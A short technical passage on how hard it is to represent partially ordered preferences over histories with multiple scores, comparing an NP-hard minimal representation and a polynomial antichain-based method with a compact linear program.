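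Drago and colleagues do prove that a different task is NP-hard. The task is to find the smallest number of scores that can represent histories when some are incomparable, so that one history is at least as good as another exactly when all its scores are at least as high. They also give a polynomial-time method that may use more scores than necessary. The number it uses equals the size of the largest group of histories in which no two can be compared.

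Even a polynomial-time method is impractical when it has to list every history. With ten states and four actions, there are up to $40^{10}$ histories of ten steps, or about ten quadrillion. The linear program for a contest with the same states and actions has 51 variables.
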